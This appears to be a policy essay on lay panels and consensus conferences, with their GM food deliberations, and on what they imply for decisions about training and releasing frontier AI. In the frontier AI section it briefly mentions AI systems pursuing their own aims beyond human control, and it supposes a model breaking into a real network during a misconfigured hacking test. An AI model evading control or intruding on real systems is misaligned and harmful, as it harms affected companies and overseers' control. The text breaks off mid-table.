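# What Lay Deliberation on Novel Technological Risks Shows for Frontier AI Decisions

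## What lay panels are and which AI decisions are at issue

A lay panel is a group of people with no special knowledge of a subject who study it, question experts, deliberate together and report what they think a decision-maker should do. Governments, museums and universities have convened such panels since the 1970s. Since 1987, many have considered contested technologies, such as genetically modified food, gene therapy and electronic surveillance. The panels advise elected bodies, ministries and companies, which make the final decisions.

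Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises similar decisions. A handful of companies decide whether to build and release systems whose risks fall on everyone and whose workings outsiders cannot check. How ordinary people have handled earlier technologies gives some evidence of whether they could usefully share in those decisions. Denmark devised the consensus conference to involve them in judging new technologies, so this account starts there.

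### A consensus conference, step by step

From 12 to 15 March 1999 the Danish Board of Technology held a consensus conference on genetically modified food. The Board was a public body that the Danish parliament had set up to assess technologies and encourage public debate about them. It had been holding consensus conferences for twelve years, and Richard Sclove's Wilson Center report *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) describes in detail how it ran them.

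The Board first appoints a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group. It then looks for volunteers, either through newspaper advertisements or by writing to a random sample of about 2,000 people. Anyone interested sends back a one-page letter about their background and reasons for applying. The Board usually receives 100 to 200 letters and picks about 15 people who roughly mirror the population and have no strong prior knowledge of the topic or stake in it. The panel is varied, but it is not a statistical sample, because even when the invitations are random, only 5 to 10 percent of people reply and the Board chooses among them. The 1999 panel had 14 members.

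The Board commissions a background paper for the panel, and the steering committee screens it. The paper covers the politics of the topic as well as the science. Over a preparatory weekend, the members discuss it with a neutral facilitator and begin to write questions. Over a second weekend, they read more and refine the questions. The 1999 panel settled on seven, according to the Italian translation of its final document, *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (Danish Board of Technology, 1999). Several concerned ecology and health. Others went well beyond what a safety regulator would normally ask, such as how to prevent a few companies from controlling the supply, price and quality of modified food, and who should pay if harm appears decades later.

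The questions determine which experts the Board needs. Accounts differ on how much say the panel has in choosing them. According to the Wilson Center, the Board assembles the experts itself, while Hendriks (2005) writes in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that the citizens choose from a list of possible presenters. In both accounts, the organisers draw up the pool of candidates. The 1999 panel heard 13 people, including plant scientists, food officials, the president of Greenpeace Denmark and the head of the patent department at an ingredients manufacturer.

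The public part lasts four days, typically in the parliament building, with journalists, politicians and interested citizens in the audience. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second day the panel cross-examines the experts, pressing on gaps and disagreements, and the experts then leave. The members spend the rest of that day and all of the third writing their report, looking for wording that everyone can accept and recording the points on which they still differ. On the fourth day the experts may correct plain errors of fact but may not comment on the panel's opinions, and the panel presents its report at a press conference. Reports usually run 15 to 30 pages. The 1999 panel's report took its seven questions in turn, giving an assessment and then recommendations for each.

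Outsiders cannot watch lay panels draft their final texts. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a May 2003 conference on environmental economics. No records of the panel's own discussions existed, so he relied on the public sessions, the documents and an interview with the project's coordinator. Researchers studying these panels usually face the same limits, which is why much of what they know comes from the final texts.

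Blok's case also shows that organisers can influence the result through the experts and briefing material they choose, without editing the report. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, but the panel's statement repeated almost word for word an environmental sociologist's points about ethics and about treating people as consumers rather than citizens. The briefing material began by assuming that environmental economics would gain influence over policy. Blok thinks this framing helps to explain why the panel answered "yes, but" instead of rejecting the method outright. This interpretation is plausible, but he had no panel with a different briefing for comparison.

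### Juries, assemblies and polls

Other formats share the basic sequence of learning, discussing and reporting. They differ in how many people take part, how long they meet and what comes out at the end. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a 2020 chapter for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, calculated averages from processes that public authorities had commissioned:

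| Format | People | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | Joint report, unanimous where possible |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, usually by majority vote |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | A single sitting | Survey results before and after |

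Hendriks gives a longer figure for the Danish consensus conference, eight days over about three months, because she counts the preparatory weekends.

Ned Crosby devised the **citizens' jury** in the United States in 1971, for 12 to 24 people sitting three to six days in a row. Canadian and Australian organisers later enlarged it, spread it over several weekends and added a two-stage lottery. They post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to random addresses, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and sex. A jury answers a question that someone else has set. *Consensus Conference*, a guide from Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, says a main difference between the formats is that a consensus conference panel has more control over its subject and witnesses and does its questioning in public.

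A **citizens' assembly** is the largest and slowest of the formats that end in written recommendations. The assemblies in the OECD data had 36 to 161 members, and most met over many weekends, which gives organisers time to find more experts when members ask for them. Members vote on the final text, and a minority report often records the losing views.

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the **deliberative poll** in 1988. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, hears and questions experts, talks in small moderated groups and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants do not have to reach agreement or write a report. The results show which opinions changed and by how much. If researchers also survey a similar group that did not attend, they can separate the effect of the event from the effect of that week's news. The drawback is that the organisers fix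 the questions in advance, so participants cannot add their own, whereas the Danish panel in 1999 added one about monopoly.

### Why Denmark, and why 1987

The Danes took the name and part of the procedure from American medicine. According to the Open University's *The consensus conference concept*, the US National Institutes of Health began holding "consensus development conferences" in the late 1970s on medical practices where the science alone did not settle what to do. Those panels consisted of experts. The Danish Board of Technology used panels of lay people instead and had experts appear as witnesses.

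It did so because technology had become a political problem. Hendriks dates the Board's founding to 1985 and traces it to public worry about technologies such as nuclear energy. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, date it to 1986 and point to that decade's disputes over biotechnology and computing. Gene technology was the sharpest case. After a heated debate, Denmark passed a law in 1986 that nearly banned the release of genetically modified organisms. As Toft (1996) puts it in *Denmark*, a law could not create trust by itself, and parliament also paid for a public information campaign from 1987 to 1990. The Board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Over the next few years it subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology around the country.

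Other countries had similar disputes but did not invent anything like this. Horst and Irwin give a cultural explanation that goes back to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician. He wanted schools where ordinary Danes would learn through conversation, and he thought farmers understood practical life better than professors did. From the late 1960s, critics of science on the Danish left drew on the same idea. They held that an expert is tied to one field, while a layperson can judge for the community as a whole. Some people find this view too flattering to laypeople, but it explains why the Board gave a panel of amateurs the last word in front of parliament. The same distrust of elites later hurt the Board. In 2002 a new prime minister attacked the "tyranny of experts", and his government put the Board on its list of bodies to close, though it survived with less money.

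The Board held 22 conferences between 1987 and 2002, and during that time the format spread abroad. Organisers in the Netherlands tried it in 1993. In Britain, the Science Museum and a public research council ran a conference on plant biotechnology in November 1994. The Independent reported that they drew its 16 members at random from about 400 people who had answered an advertisement. The members included a road sweeper and an airline pilot, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. By 2005 Hendriks had counted at least 50 conferences in 16 countries. She puts the cost of one conference at $70,000 to $200,000 and stresses that it needs strong financial support from whoever commissions it. Horst and Irwin point to a political motive for holding them, which is that European governments hoped early dialogue would prevent another conflict like those over nuclear power and modified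 food. Outside Denmark, though, the host was more often a museum, a university or a foundation than a body with a link to parliament. In 2012 Denmark repealed the act that had founded the Board. Its successor is a private foundation that has been called Democracy X since 2024, according to EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices.

### The decisions on frontier AI

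A developer makes four main decisions about a frontier model. The first is whether to train it, which means committing large amounts of computing to a system whose abilities nobody can predict exactly. The second is whether and how to release it. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The third is whether to restrict it, for example by reserving some abilities for vetted laboratories or security firms. The fourth is whether to withdraw it later, which is possible only if the developer kept the weights to itself, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

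The companies currently make all four decisions. Their executives work from the companies' own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities would call for stronger safeguards or a halt. No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a model before its developer trains or releases it. But the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it lets the European Commission step in against a model already on the market. Lay panels have some experience with questions like the release decision. In 1995 the Danish Board of Technology asked one whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all (*Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, 1995).

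Frontier models are harder to judge than most technologies because of how developers make them. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the enormous quantity of numbers that make up the model. Researchers can test a model and partly trace what happens inside it, but they cannot predict everything it will do, and it may have dangerous abilities that the tests did not reveal. Lay panels depend on experts for their facts, and even the experts who built a frontier model lack a full account of it.

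The possible harms are also very large. They include help with biological weapons, attacks on power grids or hospitals, and AI systems that pursue their own aims beyond human control. Specialists disagree deeply about how likely these harms are.

The two features can combine. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability and tells it that the target is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the test to the internet. The model might then break into a real company's network before anyone noticed. The harm would come from testing, so a panel that considered only the release decision would miss it.

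The speed of AI development is one limit on how far experience with earlier technologies carries over to AI. Hendriks estimates that a consensus conference takes six to eighteen months to prepare. A leading AI developer can release several models in that time, so a panel asked about a particular model might report after its successor had replaced it. A panel could instead consider the conditions that any model should meet before release, a question that would go out of date more slowly. But that question is more abstract, and the Danish Board found that its format worked best on topics of moderate breadth, wider than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy.

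The other limit is that the worst outcomes have no precedent. When the Board convened a panel on road pricing in 2001, its members could ask what had happened in cities that already charged drivers. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur. Expert witnesses can describe tests and reason about what might follow, but their estimates of how likely the worst case is will be personal judgments, which may differ widely.

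## Why groups of non-experts might judge rare disasters well or badly

A panel that assesses the risk of a rare disaster will probably never learn whether it was right. If it advises a government to keep an old dam in use, the dam will probably stand for decades even if the advice was reckless. Researchers cannot wait for the outcome, so they have to judge how the panel reasoned.

### What good reasoning would look like

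Suppose engineers tell a panel that a dam above a town has a 1 in a million chance of collapsing in any given year, and the government asks the panel whether to keep using it. Someone with the panel's report, and ideally a transcript, could apply five tests.

| Test | A panel considering the dam would pass if it |
|---|---|
| Getting the facts right | reported the engineers' figure correctly |
| Finding hidden assumptions | noticed, for example, that the figure takes future floods to be like past ones |
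| Responding to probability and scale | would weigh the matter differently if the chance were 1 in 100, or if 200,000 people lived below the dam instead of 200 |
| Keeping facts apart from values | separated "the chance is 1 in a million" from "that is too high for people who had no say" |
| Giving reasons that support the conclusion | based its advice on safety, cost or fairness, and not on the engineers' manners |

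A panel's report is enough to check its facts and, to some extent, its reasons. It is weak evidence of how well the panel handled probability and scale, because a panel usually receives one set of figures and gives one answer. To find out whether different figures would have changed that answer, researchers need to brief a second panel differently or ask the members directly.

Facts and values are harder to separate than the dam example suggests. An engineer who measures danger in deaths and leaves out lost homes has already judged what matters. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observe in a guide to risk controversies that laypeople and experts are often "solving different problems". *Discriminating Citizens*, by Evans and Plows of Cardiff University, therefore divides decisions about contested science into two phases. In the technical phase, people with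 relevant expertise try to establish what is true. In the political phase, citizens or their representatives decide what to do, given what is still uncertain. Evans and Plows think lay panels belong in the political phase. This division is harder to apply to rare disasters, because the main technical fact, the probability, is often itself a matter of judgment.

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of a panel's reasoning, because a panel could pass all five tests and still reject the engineers' advice, or fail most of them and happen to agree with it.

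Whether a panel is fair is a separate question from whether it judges risks well. In 2000 Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer published a widely used set of criteria for judging public participation. Some concern whether the public could accept the process: whether the participants represent the people affected, the organisers are independent, the public comes in early, the result influences policy and outsiders can see what happened. Others concern how well the organisers ran it, including whether participants had the information they needed, a clear task and a structured way of reaching a decision, all at a reasonable cost. A panel could meet all these criteria and still misread a probability, because they assess the process and not the decision. Rowe and Frewer looked at the process partly because the quality of a decision is so hard to measure.

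### Reasons to expect poor judgment

The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. His clearest evidence came from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. The probability affected their answers much less when the outcome was a painful but harmless electric shock than when it was losing $20. To avoid the shock, the median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance and $10 for a 99 percent chance. To avoid losing the money, it was $1 and $18.

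This evidence looks weaker now than it did in 2002. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a companion experiment in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. Among the 40 original participants, 70 percent preferred the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting either prize, and 35 percent preferred it when the prize was certain. Among 7,218 new participants, the figures were 47 and 51 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. Because a kiss is a pleasant prospect, the failure to replicate does not directly refute the result about shocks. But FORRT's database of replication attempts lists no other repeat of the work in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*.

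Later experiments on unpleasant outcomes support Sunstein. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that carried different chances of different side effects, and between the same pairs with each side effect replaced by the sum the student had named. The two sets of choices should have matched, but on average students switched preference in 46 percent of the pairs. They picked the option with the smaller expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) 61 percent of the time with money and 49 percent of the time with side effects. When choosing between drugs, many seemed to compare only the two worst outcomes and ignore the odds. In a further experiment that recorded which information people looked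 up, participants paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

In all these studies people answered alone, mostly about risks to themselves, and had no experts to question. Panel members probably arrive with the same tendency, but the studies do not measure how much of it survives several days of briefing. Experiments by Peter Sandman and his colleagues, reported by Sunstein, give a hint. They described equal risks from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, and from radon, a natural gas, which mostly does not. The difference in feeling affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with ordinary levels of risk reduced this only to about 2,000-fold. But the researchers concluded that people's fear could fall considerably when a trusted and neutral source explained the comparison. A well-run panel might provide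 such a source.

People struggle to judge small probabilities even when they are not upset. In another study that Sunstein describes, Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people would pay the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each group saw only one figure, and a single small number means little by itself. People seem to sort such risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat everything in a category alike. This can produce complacency as well as alarm. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seatbelt. That may be reasonable for one person on one trip, but not for a government, since a 1 in 500,000 risk to each of 200 million people means about 400 deaths. A panel advises on behalf of the whole population, so its members have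 to consider the total harm rather than the risk to one person.

People can be just as insensitive to the size of a harm. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling, where the amount makes less difference. In one of their experiments, the value of a reward mattered less to people when it was music books than when it was cash. A later replication found an effect in the same direction but about half the size, and FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* records the outcome as mixed. The experiment did not involve mass death, but the same worry applies. A disaster that kills a billion people is a thousand times worse than one that kills a million, but hardly anyone feels a thousand times worse about it. Suppose one proposal carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people and another carries the same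 risk of killing a billion. The expected deaths are 100 and 100,000, but a panel that valued both by feeling could treat them much the same.

The psychologist Paul Slovic helped explain why some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. From the late 1970s, he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that the ratings mostly reduced to two factors. One is dread, which rises when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which rises when it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely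 than lay people's did.

Slovic did not regard this as simple error, because people have good reason to care whether a risk is fair or whether they chose it. Sunstein accepts that, but thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between ordinary people and experts. The test of keeping facts separate from values helps to distinguish such concerns from probability neglect in a panel's report. A panel that wrote "this risk is small, but the people who bear it did not choose it" would be stating a value, while one that wrote "nobody can control this, so it will probably happen" would be making a factual mistake.

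Discussion can add errors of its own. In group polarization, people who begin with similar views end up with more extreme versions of them. One explanation is that members hear more arguments for the side most already favour. Another is that they want the group's approval and move in the direction it already leans. A mildly worried panel could therefore become very worried without learning anything new about the danger, and a mildly complacent one could come to dismiss it. Psychologists have produced the effect in many experiments, though often in groups without a facilitator or balanced briefing. Sunstein describes a different effect that only increases alarm. When people discuss an unlikely risk, their concern rises even if most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance, probably because talking about the disaster makes it easier to picture.

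The members also depend on experts and briefing papers that others have chosen, as the Danish panel on environmental economics did. With a familiar hazard such as traffic, members can check some of what they hear against experience. They cannot do that with a reactor or a frontier model, so if all the witnesses share a mistake, the panel will probably adopt it.

Inviting witnesses from both sides may not solve this. Sunstein cites an experiment in which W. Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting information about a danger. Some heard from government that the risk was low and from industry that it was high, and others heard the reverse. People gave more weight to the more alarming information, whichever source it came from. If panel members do the same, a panel that hears one optimist and one pessimist will lean towards the pessimist. Giving extra weight to the worse forecast can be sensible when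 the harm would be irreversible, but the panel should give that as its reason.

### Reasons to expect good judgment

A varied group can notice things that specialists miss, because people who trained in the same field tend to make the same simplifications. A nurse who works night shifts will not correct engineers' flood calculations, but she may ask who will be awake at four in the morning to open the floodgates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) add in *Probing the Improbable* that anyone who builds a model with a hoped-for answer in mind is liable to find that answer.

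How much lay scrutiny helps depends on the kind of mistake. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculations. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. No lay panel would have found that error. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. A layperson would not have found the mismatch in the code either, but could well have asked whether anyone had tested the two teams' software together.

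Cross-examination lets laypeople test claims they cannot check themselves. A panel member may not know whether a model of flood risk is sound, but she can put one hydrologist's criticism to another and see whether he answers it, changes the subject or concedes. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for experts. A "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively, a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other repeatedly. The Danish conferences, with their day of public questioning, share some of this structure. But the method works only on points somebody disputes. If both hydrologists rely on the same faulty rainfall records, neither will point out the fault. A fluent witness can also look better under questioning than a careful one.

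Laypeople may also know how institutions behave, and the usual example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers from selling their sheep. Its scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks because they assumed the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does. But in the acid peat of the hills, the grass kept absorbing it, and restrictions on some farms lasted for years. When the scientists fenced in sheep to test a remedy, farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens, so the results would be worthless. The scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason.

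Evans and Plows think people have drawn the wrong lesson from the case of the hill sheep farmers. The farmers knew about the sheep because they had spent their lives with them, which made them experts whom officials had failed to recognise. A panel of randomly chosen citizens would probably not include such a farmer. The case therefore supports calling farmers as witnesses more than asking the general public.

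Evans and Plows do credit ordinary citizens with a different skill, the ability to judge which experts to believe, which they call discrimination. Some of it comes from local experience. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear site in Cumbria had been through accidents and alarms there, and they judged official assurances in light of them. But some of it comes from living in any society with governments and companies. Most people can notice that a witness has contradicted himself or stands to profit from the answer, and most are wary of an offer that sounds too good to be true. Evans and Plows argue that citizens' juries should develop this skill and need not turn members into amateur scientists. They also count the members' lack of prior involvement as an advantage, because members don't share the commitments of either scientists or campaigners.

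The same skill can lead people to false conclusions. Evans and Plows' examples of technical judgments that people reach this way include the false claim that the MMR vaccine is dangerous. British parents who refused the vaccine around 2000 had some grounds for distrusting official reassurance, because ministers had told them that beef was safe during the mad cow disease epidemic. But their distrust was not evidence about the vaccine, which many independent studies agreed was safe.

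The last reason for confidence is that a lay panel that distrusts a precise risk figure may understand the situation better than the expert who supplied it. This follows from an argument by Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex. He argues that a calculated risk is meaningful only when people can list the possible outcomes and have some basis for their probabilities. Sometimes they have no basis for the probabilities, and sometimes they cannot even list the outcomes. Chemists once regarded CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators, as unusually harmless, and nobody had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. In such cases Stirling recommends consulting people with different backgrounds, who may raise possibilities that the specialists left out, and pursuing several options at once so that one mistake does not ruin everything.

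Sunstein treats probability neglect as an error where probabilities are available, but allows that when nobody can assign them, people may do well to compare the worst cases and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. So the dispute is largely about how often probabilities are unavailable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess catastrophic risks, takes a firmer line than Stirling. It argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to extract them from experts' opinions, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable. A panel can reason well without settling this argument, but it has to notice when a figure is one person's guess and consider the downsides of caution, since draining the dam might leave the town short of water.

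### When the expert's calculation may be wrong

Some doubt about a very low figure is justified even when the expert is competent and honest. Ord and colleagues point out that when a report gives the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Let X mean "the disaster happens" and A mean "the expert argument is sound". P(X|A) is then the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. The overall chance is

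P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Return to the dam. The engineers calculate a risk of 1 in a million, which is P(X|A). Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of collapse is 1 in 100. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00000099 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.000101

or about 1 in 10,000. That is some 100 times the engineers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. If they refined their work and cut the calculated risk to 1 in a billion, the total would hardly change. It would change a great deal if somebody revised either of the other two numbers:

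| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk of collapse if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |

A 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though flawed papers may be less common in physics than in medicine.

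Their main case is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. One of the key safety arguments was flawed. It used the survival of the Earth and other bodies through similar natural collisions as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. They corrected for the flaw and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The collider was still safe, so the chance of disaster can be very small even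 when an argument for safety is flawed.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano quoted a far smaller figure, odds below 1 in 10^40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. That figure may be right if the theory holds, but it cannot be the overall probability, because nobody can be that sure of the argument behind it.

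When the calculated risk is already close to zero, a possible flaw in the calculation raises the total estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel.

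The doubt also shrinks when experts have more than one argument. Suppose the dam's engineers have two independent arguments, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. But if both arguments rest on the same rainfall records, they are not independent and the gain may disappear. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed.

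A lay panel cannot redo the calculation behind a very low risk estimate, but it can investigate how far to trust the estimate, which would matter more. Members can ask whether anyone outside the project has repeated the work, whether a second team used different data, what the authors stood to gain and how their earlier estimates turned out. People without technical training can understand most of the answers, and these questions draw on the kind of discrimination that Evans and Plows describe.

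The formula matters less when the starting figure is high. Allowing for a small chance of error leaves a 10 percent risk at about 10 percent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the probabilities that people have claimed for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny", so the correction adds little to them. The correction would matter for a developer's claim that a particular model has a negligible chance of, say, helping someone make a biological weapon, particularly if the claim depended on a single set of tests.

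None of this shows that laypeople are good at judging whether an argument is sound. Whoever supplies the estimates, a bad one can harm the result as much as a good one can improve it. If the true chance of a flaw in the dam calculation were 1 in 10,000 and a suspicious panel put it at 1 in 10, its overall risk estimate would be about 500 times too high. A trusting panel could underestimate the risk instead. Experts also struggle to make these estimates. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has a good idea of P(X|not A) for a collider disaster. They proposed an interdisciplinary group of experts, not a lay panel, and they deny that their argument is a case against expertise.

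Researchers could test lay judgment directly by giving panels two expert arguments, one with a known flaw, and checking whether members trusted the sound one more. A panel that distrusted both equally would fail this test, even though its written report would look prudent.

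## Written records: panels on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that engineers have inserted in a laboratory, for instance to make maize poisonous to insect pests. They were usually the subject of a country's first consensus conference. By the end of 1999, organisers outside Denmark had held at least 19 conferences, 10 of them on GM crops or food (Marris and Joly, 1999, *Between Consensus and Citizens*). Several panels therefore answered much the same question with different members, witnesses and governments. A strength or mistake that recurs across them is less likely to be peculiar to one group.

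### Britain, 1994

The British panel met before GM food had become a public controversy. Levidow (2007) recounts in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* that the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council was reluctant to fund it until the organisers at the Science Museum settled on crops, "the least contentious" area of biotechnology. According to the Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, a steering committee chose the 16 members to form a cross-section by age, sex, education and region, whereas The Independent reported that they were drawn at random.

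Over two weekends the members agreed on seven questions, including how plant biotechnology would affect consumers, what moral problems it raised and whether anyone could regulate it effectively. A month before the public conference, they also planned to ask why anyone needed the technology and what it would do to developing countries.

After three days of hearings, the panel wrote that biotechnology "could change the world", but that society would have to adapt its economic and social structures to get the benefits and limit the risks. It wanted compulsory labels on GM food so that shoppers could choose, and it opposed any extension of patent rights. It rated British regulation among the strictest anywhere but thought it could be improved. The organisers read the panel's text as "qualified support" for the technology. Genetics Forum, a campaign group, reprinted parts of it under the title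 "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with the government.

Both sides could use the text partly because it left things out. In their discussions, members had worried about who was "in control" of the technology, including who set research priorities and who would answer for mistakes. The final draft mostly reduced these worries to safety controls and patents. The sociologist Derrick Purdue, whose study Levidow draws on, found that the organisers had told the panel to write a single report with no minority views. The Open University paper calls the result informative but not particularly innovative, and attributes this to the need for agreement, which tends to remove bold proposals.

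### France, 1998

The argument had already started in France. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, had applied through France to sell an insect-resistant maize, Bt176, across the European Union. In February 1997 the French government allowed people to import and eat the maize but not to grow it, an unpopular decision. That November a new government allowed farmers to grow it and announced a consensus conference in the same press release. Eight campaign groups complained that ministers were consulting the public about a decision they had already made.

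Parliament's technology assessment office ran the conference under one of its members, the socialist deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut. It had six months, about half the time the Danish Board of Technology considers necessary. The steering committee had seven academics and no interest group representatives. It hired a marketing agency to find the panel because it feared that newspaper advertisements would attract "submarines" planted by pressure groups. Le Déaut's interviews with experts for his own inquiry supplied the themes for the panel's training and the list of witnesses it could choose from.

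Several environmental groups stayed away because they were convinced that people sympathetic to GM crops would steer the panel, and the organisers were just as afraid that opponents would. Marris and Joly conclude that both sides underestimated the panel members, who interrupted their teachers and the experts to bring them back to the points the panel cared about. The newspaper Libération ran a headline about citizens being discourteous to specialists.

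The panel questioned 27 experts, including representatives of Novartis and Monsanto, and then spent 20 hours overnight writing its report. It accepted GM crops on conditions, an answer observers summed up as "yes, but". It wanted companies to keep GM and ordinary products separate and label them, and the state to pay for more public research on ecological risks. It also asked for representatives of society in the regulatory system, new liability laws and an end to the use of antibiotic marker genes. Some members wanted a moratorium until these conditions were met. Marris and Joly note that campaigners often quoted this passage without the conditions, and that several witnesses had urged the panel to ask for a moratorium.

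The panel gave ecological and economic reasons. It warned that GM rapeseed could spread uncontrollably through pollen and seed, and wrote that multinational companies were using their dominant position to sell technologies that could leave farmers financially dependent. It did not take up the companies' argument that the world needs GM crops to feed the poor, and it remarked on the gap between the companies' public relations and reality.

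### Three panels in March 1999

In March 1999, Canada, Australia and Denmark each held a consensus conference on GM food. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared the three.

*Involving the Public in the Canadian Biotechnology Policy Process* (Breckenridge and Hoeppel, 2003) describes a panel of 15 people whom the University of Calgary chose from about 150 applicants, excluding anyone tied to the industry or to an advocacy group. The members set the agenda and shortlisted the experts, and the organisers wanted those experts to represent opposing views. The panel met in public from 5 to 7 March, and its report covered ethics, legislation, the environment, economic and social effects, and consumers' health.

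The Australian conference followed from 10 to 12 March in Canberra. A consumers' association proposed it and the Australian Museum convened it. A market research company picked the 14 panel members from people who had answered newspaper advertisements. The Sydney Morning Herald reported beforehand that members had to know little about the subject. The panel questioned 13 witnesses, worked through the night and delivered a unanimous report. Participedia's *Australian Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Food* (2015) lists the report's sections, which covered multinational corporations, ethics and alternatives to gene technology as well as science and risk.

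The Danish conference began on the day the Australian one ended. The Danish panel wanted strict regulation rather than a ban. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, it also wanted more public money for research so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they supervised.

The table sets what the five panels wanted done about physical harm beside what they wanted done about power and choice.

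| Panel | Harm to health or nature | Control, choice and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Britain 1994 | Improve already strict safety rules | Label GM food; do not extend patent rights |
| France 1998 | Research ecological risks; drop antibiotic marker genes | Separate, trace and label products; pass liability laws; give society a place in regulation |
| Canada 1999 | Use peer-reviewed research from several disciplines; replace antibiotic marker genes | Monitor concentration in the food industry; review patent law; make the advisory committee independent; adopt a labelling policy |
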